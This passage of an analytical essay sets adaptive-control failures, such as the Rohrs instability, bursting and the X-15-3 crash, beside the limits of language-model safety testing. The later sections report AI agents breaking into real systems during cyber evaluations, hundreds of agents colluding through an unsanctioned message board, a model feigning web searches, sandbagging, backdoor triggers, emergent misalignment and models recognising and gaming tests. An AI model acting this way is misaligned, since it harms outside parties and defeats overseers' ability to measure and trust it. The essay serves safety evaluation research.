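| 2.0 | $0.5\sin 8t$ | Output appears to settle, but $k_y$ drifts until the loop is unstable |
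| 0 | 3.0 (constant) | Output settles for a long time with a fixed error, then the loop becomes unstable |

With the starting gains, the loop shifts a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second by 180 degrees but one at 8 radians per second by only 133, which explains why the first two runs differed. In the unstable run, the gains were still well inside the range that is safe for fixed gains, so an operator comparing each gain with its calculated limit would have had no warning.

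The run with the constant input and the disturbance $0.5\sin 8t$ is closer to the drift example, and we can follow most of it by hand. With a constant reference, the output settles at the right value whenever

$$\frac{2k_r}{1-2k_y} = 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad k_r = \tfrac12 - k_y.$$

This is a line of gain pairs, and a constant reference doesn't determine which pair the controller reaches. But the disturbance pushes the gains along the line. The same leftover sine wave appears in the measured output and in the error, so their product has a positive average and $k_y$ keeps falling. If the wave has amplitude $A$, $k_y$ falls by about $A^2/4$ per second, averaged over a cycle. At the start $A$ is about 0.55, so $k_y$ falls by roughly 0.08 per second.

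The Routh–Hurwitz test puts the complete plant's stability limit at $k_y = -17.0$. Allowing for changes in $A$ along the way, the gain should reach that limit in about ten minutes, which roughly agrees with the published run. The designer's simplified model has no such limit, and a more negative $k_y$ only makes that model's plant settle faster.

A weaker disturbance delays the failure without preventing it. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability varies with the inverse square of the disturbance that remains at the output. A disturbance one tenth as large would therefore take about a hundred times as long, or more than sixteen hours, so a test lasting one working day would end before the failure appeared. They also tried a plant whose fast part was slower and less damped, with a disturbance of only $0.1\sin 8t$. The drift was slower, but the limit on $k_y$ was much nearer,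 at about $-4.4$, and the loop became unstable in about the same time.

### What survived the argument

The 1983 report concluded that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be considered as serious practical alternatives" to other methods unless someone removed these weaknesses. In a revised version with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) accepted such algorithms where engineers could guarantee stability by other means, perhaps by switching to a backup controller already known to be stable. The earlier report had also listed any reference input that leaves a lasting error as a cause of instability, but the 1985 article dropped this from its conclusions.

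Åström replied in a commentary printed directly after Rohrs and colleagues' article. He agreed that the simulations showed a real problem and thanked Rohrs for challenging "the adaptive establishment", but he didn't think infinite gain fully explained it. He attributed the trouble to using a constant reference to determine two gains when it carries enough information for only one. The gains could then end up anywhere on a curve, and disturbances would move them along it. A strong enough low-frequency sine wave would determine both gains and stop the drift. If nobody can count on such a signal, the engineer can follow Åström's rule, "don't fit a model to bad data", by monitoring the input and either adding small test signals or switching adaptation off when the input is too uninformative.

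This explains the slow drift better than infinite gain does, because it identifies the line the gains move along and suggests a remedy. But it doesn't remove the original worry. Rohrs and colleagues had already conceded in the 1985 text that informative inputs can help, but warned that the controller may still tolerate only extremely small modeling errors. The input also has to be informative at low frequencies, since the sine wave at 16.1 radians per second carried plenty of information and still destabilized the loop.

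Two decades later, Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, described the Rohrs example as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms. He still thought practitioners had good reason to distrust the technology, and that confidence in it depended on explaining and remedying such failures. Another item on his list is probably more useful than the infinite-gain theorem. An identified model of a plant is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so a controller change that follows the adaptive law may itself cause instability.

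In the Rohrs example, the simplified model and the complete plant both settle smoothly at $k_y = -1$. At $k_y = -17.1$, the model predicts a very fast and smooth response, while the complete plant oscillates with growing swings. Whether the omitted factor matters depends on the gain, which the adaptive law changes. An engineer who finds the model accurate at the starting gains therefore hasn't shown that it will be accurate at the gains the system reaches later.

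The 1983 verdict was too sweeping, but the criticism of the proofs was correct. The proofs assumed away the high-frequency behavior that every physical plant has, and the published algorithms had no protection against it. A hard limit of $-10$ on $k_y$ would have stopped the slow drift well short of instability. Choosing that limit still requires a rough idea of how fast the unmodeled dynamics are, since $-10$ is safe and $-20$ is not.

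### The loss of the X-15-3

Control engineers often cite the crash of the X-15-3 in November 1967 as the classic failure of an adaptive controller. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. According to later investigations, the controller played a smaller and different role in the accident than that reputation suggests.

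The controller, the MH-96, raised its gain until the aircraft's control loop began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted the gain to keep that oscillation below a preset size, as NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains. It did not use the Lyapunov method. Its approach made sense for an aircraft that left most of the atmosphere and came back. In very thin air the control surfaces have almost no effect, so the gain rose to its maximum. As the air thickened on the way down, the gain was supposed to fall.

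The gain did not always fall in time. Slack in the mechanical linkages kept the loop from really closing until a disturbance was large enough to take it up, so the gain could stay at its maximum after the aircraft had entered air where that value was too high. The actuators were also limited to moving the control surfaces at 26 degrees per second. At one oscillation per second, this allows a swing of only about 4 degrees each way. If the controller commands more, the surface lags behind the command, and the extra lag pushes the loop toward the reinforcing feedback that Rohrs and colleagues later described. According to NASA's account, on two flights other than the accident flight, probably earlier ones, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because the pitch axis was using all the available control.

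The controller also masked faults. Over 65 flights, eight electronic components failed without affecting performance, and only maintenance technicians noticed. When one channel failed, the other could raise its gain to compensate. Pilots generally liked the system, especially during reentry, where it damped the aircraft's motions earlier than the fixed-gain system on the other two X-15s. The controller could therefore have a long record of good flights even though it sometimes operated at dangerous gains.

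The accident began with an experiment unrelated to flight control. Engineers had fitted the right wingtip with a probe driven by a commercial motor. According to NASA (2015), the probe had flown on the X-15 at lower altitudes without trouble, and the program accepted it for all flight conditions. Nobody knew that the motor contained a high-voltage component, which could arc in thin air.

Barshi, Statler and Orr describe the sequence in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on, and the controller's pitch and roll dampers disengaged. The pilot, Michael Adams, was using an attitude display with two modes, and NASA identifies the lack of a clear mode indication as a primary contributing factor. Ground controllers could see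 erratic data, but they kept telling Adams that the flight looked good. The aircraft drifted sideways, went into a spin, and came out about half a minute later in an inverted dive. Then the MH-96 entered a violent oscillation, driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later.

Dydek and colleagues gave the adaptive controller a central role in their explanation of the crash. They simulated the X-15 with its MH-96 adaptive controller and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated X-15 drifted in heading, left its planned path and went into a rapidly rolling dive, much as the real one had. A modern adaptive controller designed with a Lyapunov proof recovered from the same simulated failure. They concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been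 safe with such a controller.

That conclusion goes well beyond the simulation. They had no recorded flight data and chose the 80% figure themselves, and their simulated aircraft never recovered from the spin, although the real one did. The actuator model they describe limits how far the surfaces can move, to 30 degrees either way, but omits the limit on their speed that kept the real oscillation going. The proof behind the replacement controller therefore gives little evidence of whether it would have avoided that oscillation. In their later article *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) wrote more cautiously that the interplay of controller and aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

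The strongest challenge to the usual story came from Orr and Dennehy, who had both worked on NASA's 2014 review. In a 2017 analysis in the *Journal of Aircraft*, they found that adaptation was not a causal factor. They blamed the filters that kept the controller from shaking the aircraft's structure, because engineers had designed those filters without accounting for the actuators' speed limit. According to NASA's 1971 account, engineers discovered shortly before the first flight with the MH-96 that the tail surfaces could resonate, and they added a deep filter at the resonant frequency. The filter delayed the control signal enough to cause new oscillations, so the engineers made it less deep and lowered the range of allowed gains. This compromise left less room for the further delay from a saturated actuator.

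Barshi and colleagues place more blame on the adaptive system. They list its known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain and the design of its gain control among the contributing factors, and they think Adams could probably have prevented the final oscillation by switching the system off. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if we separate the MH-96 as a whole from the rule that changed its gain. Nobody disputes that the oscillation in the flight control system helped destroy the aircraft. If Orr and Dennehy are right, a controller with the same filters and a fixed gain of similar size could have failed in the same way.

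The X-15-3 is therefore a better example of unmodeled dynamics than of learning gone wrong. The filter design did not account for the actuator's speed limit, and the probe was approved without accounting for how thin air would affect its motor. NASA still pursued adaptation. For the Space Launch System, a heavy rocket, it added an adaptive part to a fixed-gain controller, and in 2013 it flew more than 100 test trajectories with that design on an F/A-18 jet.

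### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers of language models rely on their expectations, rather than an equation, to judge which behaviors a given round of training could change, and they choose their tests accordingly. In the studies of benign fine-tuning, researchers knew to test refusals, but *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found a change that a refusal test would mostly have missed.

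"Emergent Misalignment" describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws without mentioning them. On eight hand-picked, open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or offering malicious advice. The original model gave none. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%, which is a fairer estimate of how often an ordinary user would notice the problem. An open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, fine-tuned the same way, reached about 5% on the hand-picked questions.

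Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user's request explained that it was for a computer security class. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the result. The model trained on insecure code without that explanation still refused most harmful requests, unlike a comparison model trained to comply with them. A developer who checked only coding ability and refusals could have concluded that little had changed.

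In another version, the training data contained insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the phrase was present and almost never when it was absent. No number of test questions would have revealed the problem unless some included the phrase.

Later work made the effect easier to produce and study. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of dangerous sports. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while remaining coherent in more than 99% of their responses, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion weights. These results weaken the suspicion that emergent misalignment is just damage from training on broken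 code, and they show that it is not limited to programming or to very large models.

Researchers disagree about why emergent misalignment happens. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces it to patterns of activity inside the model that are associated with morally questionable characters in its original training text. On this account, fine-tuning strengthens a character the model could already imitate. Models became more misaligned when researchers directly strengthened those patterns and less misaligned when they suppressed them, which is better evidence than a correlation. In the same work, training on a few hundred benign examples could largely restore good behavior.

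Soligo, Turner and colleagues put more weight on how easily a model learns a behavior. They could train a model to give bad medical advice and behave normally elsewhere, but only by adding a penalty for changing its behavior in other areas. Without the penalty, the model became generally misaligned, a solution that fitted the data more efficiently and was more stable. This is compatible with the persona account, since adopting an existing character may be the efficient solution. But developers can't yet use either account to predict, before training, which new dataset will have broad effects. The security class control suggests that the apparent intention behind an answer matters a great deal, and an automatic filter applied only to the answers would treat both datasets alike.

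The comparison with the Rohrs plant is therefore only partial. Someone who knows about the factor $229/(s^2+30s+229)$ can calculate a safe gain, but a developer who knows about emergent misalignment can't calculate how broad the test set needs to be. The developer should still add open-ended questions to it.

### When the test environment is not isolated

An evaluation also depends on assumptions about its environment. In cybersecurity tests, a model tries to break into computer systems, and the most important assumption is that those systems are not real. That assumption failed several times in the summer of 2026.

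*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during such tests. The evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic attributed the incidents only partly to this error. It also judged the models' behavior misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

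Some of the evidence is hard to interpret because the models had been given false information. A model willing to attack what it has been told is a practice target may not be willing to attack a real company. It matters more that the models discounted evidence that the target was real. A model that keeps attacking despite such evidence may also do so in ordinary use, where instructions are often incomplete or wrong. The evaluators had designed the tests to measure skill, and they discovered this tendency because the isolation failed.

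The incident that METR, a nonprofit evaluator of AI models, investigated in August 2026 also involved interaction between agents. During a cybersecurity evaluation that July, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than at stealing the answers.

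Contact between agents creates a danger that tests of a single agent don't measure. It also undermines the statistics. Evaluators usually treat repeated runs as independent samples. If the outcomes of any two runs have a correlation $\rho$, then $n$ runs carry only as much information about an average success rate as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 1,200 runs, a correlation of just 0.01 reduces the effective number to about 92. The correlation here is an illustration, since METR's findings don't supply one, but agents that share what they have learned could easily exceed it. The score would then look far more precise than it is, and it would describe a group of cooperating agents instead of the single agent that the evaluators meant to test.

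Some of these assumptions are easy to check. Before and during a test, engineers can verify from inside the environment that it has no route to the outside. They can also look for traffic between agents that shouldn't be communicating. But someone has to write the assumption down first. The X-15 program didn't test the probe's motor at low pressure because nobody had listed air pressure as a condition of the motor's approval.

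## Tests that do not exercise the system enough

An adaptive controller can work well for a long time and then, without any change in the plant, swing violently for a short while and settle again. Control engineers call this bursting. A controller that holds everything steady produces data with almost no information, yet it keeps adjusting its parameters to fit them. Anderson's list of the field's failures includes bursting and the Rohrs example.

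### How a burst develops

Anderson's example is the plant

$$\dot y + c\,y = b\,u.$$

Suppose the true values are $b = c = 1$. The designer wants the closed loop to have a bandwidth of 5 radians per second, which here means a pole at −5, so that any deviation dies out like $e^{-5t}$. The controller commands $u = -ky + lr$, where $r$ is the reference, and calculates both gains from its estimates $\hat b$ and $\hat c$:

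$$k = \frac{5-\hat c}{\hat b}, \qquad l = \frac{5}{\hat b}.$$

With correct estimates, $k = 4$ and $l = 5$.

Now hold the reference constant. The plant settles where $y = (b/c)\,u$, so the steady data reveal the ratio $b/c$ and nothing else. The estimates $\hat b = \hat c = -0.5$ fit that record perfectly. But they give $k = -11$ and $l = -10$, and the real loop becomes

$$\dot y = -y + 11y - 10r = 10\,(y - r).$$

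The pole is now at +10. The output could still stay at exactly the right value, but any deviation from it doubles every 0.07 seconds.

The estimates can make the loop unstable before they fall as far as −0.5. If both equal $p$, the true pole is at $-5/p$. As $p$ falls from 1 toward zero, the loop responds faster and looks better, but the gain $k = 5/p - 1$ grows without limit. A designer who knows that $b$ is positive can forbid negative estimates, but small positive ones can still cause instability because real actuators lag. With the two 0.1-second lags from the drift example, this loop becomes unstable at $k = 24.2$, when both estimates have fallen to about 0.2.

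Noise and small disturbances can move the estimates along the line $\hat b = \hat c$, much as they moved the gains in the Rohrs experiments, and steady data do not correct this drift. Once the loop becomes unstable, $y$ and $u$ change quickly, and these richer signals let the estimator distinguish $b$ from $c$ and find the correct values. Then $k$ returns to about 4 and the output settles. With the signals steady again, the drift resumes. An engineer who inspects the controller just after a burst of instability will find accurate estimates and a stable loop.

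España and Praly (1993), in *On the Global Dynamics of Adaptive Systems*, traced such a cycle in detail for a simple discrete-time plant. In each burst, the output grew, the parameter was corrected and the system returned to normal, all within a very short time. The drift between bursts could be very slow, so a test might easily fit inside one quiet period.

### How varied the signals must be

Persistent excitation, the condition that rules out this kind of ambiguity, has an exact definition. Let $\phi$ be the vector of signals that the unknown coefficients multiply, and add up the information they carry over a window of length $T$:

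$$M(t) = \int_t^{t+T} \phi(s)\,\phi(s)^{\top}\,ds.$$

*Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard requirement that, for some fixed window length $T$, every eigenvalue of the matrix $M(t)$ must lie between two positive constants, $k_a$ and $k_b$, no matter when the window starts.

The lower limit is the important one because it requires that, in every window of length $T$, the signals carry at least a fixed amount of information about every combination of parameters. The upper limit only rules out signals that grow without bound.

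For Anderson's plant, $\dot y = -cy + bu$, so $\phi = (-y, u)$. A constant input $u_0$ gives $y = u_0$, and the integral is

$$u_0^2\,T\begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

This matrix has eigenvalues $2u_0^2T$ and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction $(1,1)$, in which $b$ and $c$ change by equal amounts, so no positive $k_a$ exists. A larger constant input or a longer record doesn't help. If the input is $\sin t$ instead, the smallest eigenvalue over one period is about 0.6 once the plant has settled into a steady oscillation, and the data determine both coefficients.

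If a linear plant's transfer function has $m$ unknown coefficients in its numerator and $n$ in its denominator, the input needs at least $m+n$ distinct frequencies to identify them. The rule counts $+\omega$ and $-\omega$ separately, so a sine wave supplies two frequencies and a constant supplies one. This matches the number of equations each input provides, because the response to a sine wave has an amplitude and a phase, while the response to a constant has only a size. Anderson's plant has two unknowns, so one sine wave is enough.

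The rule leaves out how strong the signals must be. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, analyzes the plant $y(t+1) = \theta_0 y(t) + a + u(t)$, where $\theta_0$ is unknown and the controller's model omits the constant offset $a$. There is only one parameter to learn, so a constant reference $y_0$ satisfies the counting rule. The loop has a resting point at which the output is exactly $y_0$ and the estimate is wrong by $a/y_0$. For a positive offset and reference, linearizing around that point shows that it is stable only if

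$$\frac{a}{y_0} < 1 - \frac{\gamma y_0^2}{2(\alpha + y_0^2)},$$

where $\gamma$ sets the speed of adaptation and $\alpha$ keeps the adaptive law from dividing by zero. In Åström's example, $\alpha = \gamma = 0.1$ and $y_0 = 1$, so the limit is about 0.955. An offset of 0.9 is therefore tolerable, although the controller estimates $\theta_0$ as 2.4 when it is really 1.5. Turning the reference down to 0.9 would make the same resting point unstable. España and Praly found the same weakness in their similar plant. Bursts can continue under a persistently exciting reference if it is too weak compared with the disturbance.

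Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proved a more general result with a short construction. He takes any wrong set of parameters and makes the signals so weak that its predictions differ from the true ones by less than some tiny amount. A disturbance supplies exactly that difference, so the data fit the wrong parameters perfectly. Any estimator that learns correctly from clean, varied data will then settle on them. When strong signals return, the prediction error can be as large as those signals times the distance between the wrong and true parameters. Making the original disturbance smaller doesn't reduce this worst case. Tsakalis chose the signals and the disturbance to be as unhelpful as possible, so the result shows that such errors can happen, but not how often they will.

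### Probing a system while using it

In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that a controller with an uncertain model has to steer the system and also learn about it, so that it can steer better later. He called this dual control. The two aims conflict because the command that reveals the most about the system is often not the one that gives the smallest error now.

In a simple example, a plant responds to a command $u$ with output $bu$ plus noise of variance 1, and the target output is 1. The controller estimates that $b = 1$, with variance $P = 1$. Leaving out the noise, the expected squared error is $(u-1)^2 + Pu^2$. The cautious command $u = 0.5$ minimizes this at 0.5, whereas $u = 1$ gives an expected error of 1. But the larger command reduces the variance of $b$ to 0.5, compared with 0.8 after the cautious one. If the estimate stays at 1 and the controller learns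 nothing further, this lowers the expected error by about 0.11 on every later step, which makes up for the larger initial error after about five steps. A controller that minimizes only the immediate error gives smaller commands when it is more uncertain about $b$, so it learns less from them.

Calculating the best compromise exactly is too hard for most real plants, so engineers usually use the two remedies Åström proposed for the Rohrs example. They stop adapting while the signals are poor, or they add probing signals.

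Stopping adaptation protects a good estimate from noise, but the estimate stays accurate only while the plant stays the same. A common way to stop adaptation is a dead zone, which makes the adaptive law ignore errors below a threshold. Tsakalis showed that dead zones can't guarantee small errors if the plant slowly changes. While the signals are quiet, the true parameters can move in a direction that doesn't affect the output, so the estimator can't detect the change. The error appears as soon as strong signals return.

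Probing can detect such changes, but it disturbs the process people are trying to run. On a vehicle, it might mean small throttle changes that serve no other purpose. The probing signal has to be strong compared with the disturbances, as Åström's example shows. Probing is much less disruptive in a simulation or on a test stand, but engineers still have to do it, and simulations of NASA's adaptive rocket controller did not exercise its adaptation.

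### Prompts that miss the situations that matter

Safety tests of language models often fall short because they cover too few situations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how much this matters at OpenAI, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. They cut off real conversations with an earlier model after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted several kinds of misbehavior in these replies. The researchers compared the resulting forecasts with what happened after release, and with forecasts from "Challenging Prompts", an OpenAI test set built from real prompts that had previously made models misbehave.

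In 13 cases, the real rate of a misbehavior changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulated conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while the challenging prompts did so in 7, about as good as chance. Challenging prompts that target known trouble spots may still be useful for finding severe failures, but in this comparison they were a poor guide to whether ordinary users would see more or less misbehavior.

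The simulated conversations could also reveal problems that nobody had written a test for. GPT-5.1 had begun to use its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues call this "calculator hacking". It was the only significant new misalignment that they knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the period. An automated audit of simulated conversations would have found it before release, but they ran the audit afterwards, and catching one fairly common behavior is little evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

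The numerical forecasts were less dependable. For GPT-5.4, the method predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming nothing had changed since the previous model, though they did better where the rates had changed substantially.

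Test length also matters. OpenAI paused the internal deployment of a model designed for long tasks after safety incidents, then built evaluations from the failures it observed. It advises matching evaluations to the mix and length of real tasks, since a series of individually permitted actions can lead to a bad result. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins et al., 2026) found that conclusions about the effects of fine-tuning can change with the safety benchmark and the evaluator that scores it. Automated safety judgments were also unreliable when the fine-tuned model's answers were incoherent.

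### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

A model may have an ability that it doesn't show when testers ask for it in the obvious way. Capability elicitation means making a serious effort to draw out a model's abilities to find out what it can do. It matters most when a developer wants to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous, because a low score supports that argument only if the testers got the model's best performance.

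Researchers study this problem using models that underperform on purpose, a behavior called sandbagging. A password-locked model, for example, answers correctly when the prompt contains a particular string and badly otherwise. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning on a few correct answers as a strong method for recovering a hidden ability, and the most widely used one.

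Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, got similar results by directly setting one coordinate of the model's internal activity to the level associated with honest answers. In eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between the sandbagged and honest scores.

Weaker methods reportedly fail to undo sandbagging because the intervention works only above a threshold. Accuracy stays at the sandbagged level until the intervention is almost at full strength, so a tester who applies it at half strength sees no improvement and could easily conclude that the model lacks the ability. A direction found with grade-school science questions released withheld knowledge about hazardous subjects, but the right direction differed depending on whether prompting, fine-tuning or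 reinforcement learning had caused the sandbagging.

These are small models with locks that researchers installed themselves, and the researchers knew how well the models could perform without them. Someone testing a new frontier model has no such baseline, so when they fail to elicit an ability, they can't tell whether the model lacks it or the method failed.

Unlike Feldbaum's controller, testers of AI models can copy the weights and fine-tune the copy. Probing then takes money and computing time but doesn't disturb the model people are using. This works only if the copy can't affect anything outside the test, a condition that was not met in the cybersecurity incidents of summer 2026.

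### Models that recognize a test

Unlike an electric motor, a language model may behave differently in a test than in service, because it can often tell from the prompt that someone is testing it. Researchers call the ability to spot a test evaluation awareness, and they distinguish it from any tendency to act on that knowledge.

Models can tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models a mixture of transcripts from both and asked which were which. It scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best. This year's model may therefore recognize an evaluation as a test even if the same evaluation seemed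 realistic to last year's model.

Measurements of this ability also depend on the questions used to elicit it. Li and colleagues picked the best questions for each model from a pool of twenty and found that a fixed set could underestimate a model's AUROC by up to 0.08.

OpenAI's routine tests appear to be even easier to spot. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it identified 98.9% to 100% of those from each set of traditional tests as tests, largely from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It also classified 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of the researchers' simulated conversations as tests. In principle, a model that behaved well only when it recognized a test could look almost perfect in the traditional tests and behave well in about one real conversation in nineteen. But GPT-5.2 made these judgments when asked, which doesn't show that it considers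 the question unprompted. In its written reasoning, it mentioned being in an alignment test in 26.8% of one set of scheming tests and in 0.018% of real conversations.

Chinese models are also showing this trend. Research by the Singapore lab Neo Research found that they went from almost no evaluation awareness to near the American level within a few months (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*). In the same research, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on evaluation awareness (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*).

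It is harder to say how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior. System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, now contain some measurements. According to Li and colleagues, the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows spoken awareness of testing rising from 20% to 80% during training. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that this awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the 43% figure and objects that the card gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. The objection is sound, because readers can't adjust a safety score without knowing whether awareness raised it and by how much.

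Better evidence comes from experiments that change only a model's awareness of being tested. A system-card passage quoted in a forum thread by Ivanov describes one such experiment at Anthropic. When researchers suppressed an internal signal associated with testing, the model's misaligned behavior increased moderately but stayed below the rate of the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. At least some of the tested model's good behavior in audits therefore depended on how it internally represented the situation.

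*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment on a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. The author added one line to the prompt saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers one task and one wording.

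Hsu and Arnesen (2026), at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compares six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially, and naming the wrong purpose made them substantially worse. This may also explain the Fable result, because the added line identified the situation as a test of behavior, not just as a test.

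Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, and it can inflate capability scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. Running more trials of a recognizable test doesn't correct these errors, because it only measures more precisely how the model behaves when it recognizes that test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains that the company now combines fixed tests with adversarial audits and with monitoring during training and deployment.

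### What 3,000 clean trials establish

Suppose a model never detects that it is being tested, and testers run $n$ independent trials without seeing a failure. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$. After 3,000 trials with no failures, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% on prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts.

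A failure that depends on a rare trigger can easily escape such a test. If one conversation in a million contains the trigger, the chance that 3,000 trials include it even once is $1-(1-10^{-6})^{3000}$, or 0.3%. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the chance that $m$ tests miss something with frequency $\epsilon$ and that $N$ later uses then meet it:

$$(1-\epsilon)^m\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^N\right] \approx e^{-m\epsilon}\left(1-e^{-N\epsilon}\right).$$

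The table applies this to the one-in-a-million trigger, with ten million conversations after release.

| Clean trials | Failure rate below (95% confidence) | Chance that the tests include the trigger | Chance that the tests miss it and users then meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 9.5% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 63% | 37% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 95% | 5% |

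These figures assume that testers sample prompts from the same mix that users will send. If testers write the prompts themselves and none contains the trigger, they have no chance of finding it, no matter how many prompts they test.

One way to test with fewer samples is to measure how close each prompt comes to producing a failure, instead of only counting failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates each query's probability of eliciting a harmful behavior, then extrapolates from the highest values in the sample to the worst case in a much larger deployment. This can work if the rare cases are extreme versions of the common ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* points out that if the failure belongs to a separate, rare mode missing from the sample, the fitted curve describes only the ordinary cases. A password lock and the trigger phrase in the emergent misalignment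 experiments would both be such modes.

Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations more likely to cause failures, then correcting the estimated failure rate for the oversampling. This resembles a probing signal, and it can find a rare failure with much less testing. Testers still need some idea of which conversations to oversample.

### Why ordinary use is weak evidence about rare failures

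If a product has already handled millions of conversations without serious trouble, that is good evidence about common misbehavior, and the simulated conversations at OpenAI show how useful real traffic can be. The same record is much weaker evidence about rare behavior, for the same reason that a controller learns little from a constant reference. Many conversations are variations on familiar requests, and another thousand of them test the same responses again.

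A system can also have a clean record because nobody noticed its failures. Williams and colleagues say that detecting deceptive behavior often relies on the model revealing its intent in its written reasoning, which future models may not do. How often ordinary users trigger a failure is almost useless for predicting how often people will trigger it on purpose. A weakness that one customer in a million finds by accident may take an attacker only an afternoon to find. New tools can also create situations that could not have come up in any earlier conversation.

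Engineers have a rule for deciding when they have tested a linear plant enough, but no such rule is known for language models. The rule works for Anderson's plant because its equation has only two unknown numbers. Once the response to one sine wave has determined them, the engineer can calculate the response to any other input. A model's good behavior on one set of prompts doesn't determine its behavior on the rest in this way. Suppose a locked model's password is a string of eight lowercase letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, and the model could behave identically on all but one. Without some limit on how sharply a model's behavior can change between prompts, testing any number of other prompts can't establish how it responds to the password.

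Cao and colleagues offer a more modest approach for plants whose signals aren't rich enough. Their algorithm identifies which combinations of parameters the data can determine, and is guaranteed to learn only those accurately. With a constant input to Anderson's plant, the data would determine the difference between $b$ and $c$ but not their sum. A developer can't make this calculation for a language model, but can list the kinds of prompts, the tools and the task lengths that the tests included, and limit the safety claim to those.

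## Systems that change as fast as they can be checked

A test result can already be outdated when it is published if the system changed during testing, even if the testers state exactly which prompts, tools and task lengths they covered. Much of what adaptive control engineers learned about this problem concerns how fast adaptation can run compared with everything around it.

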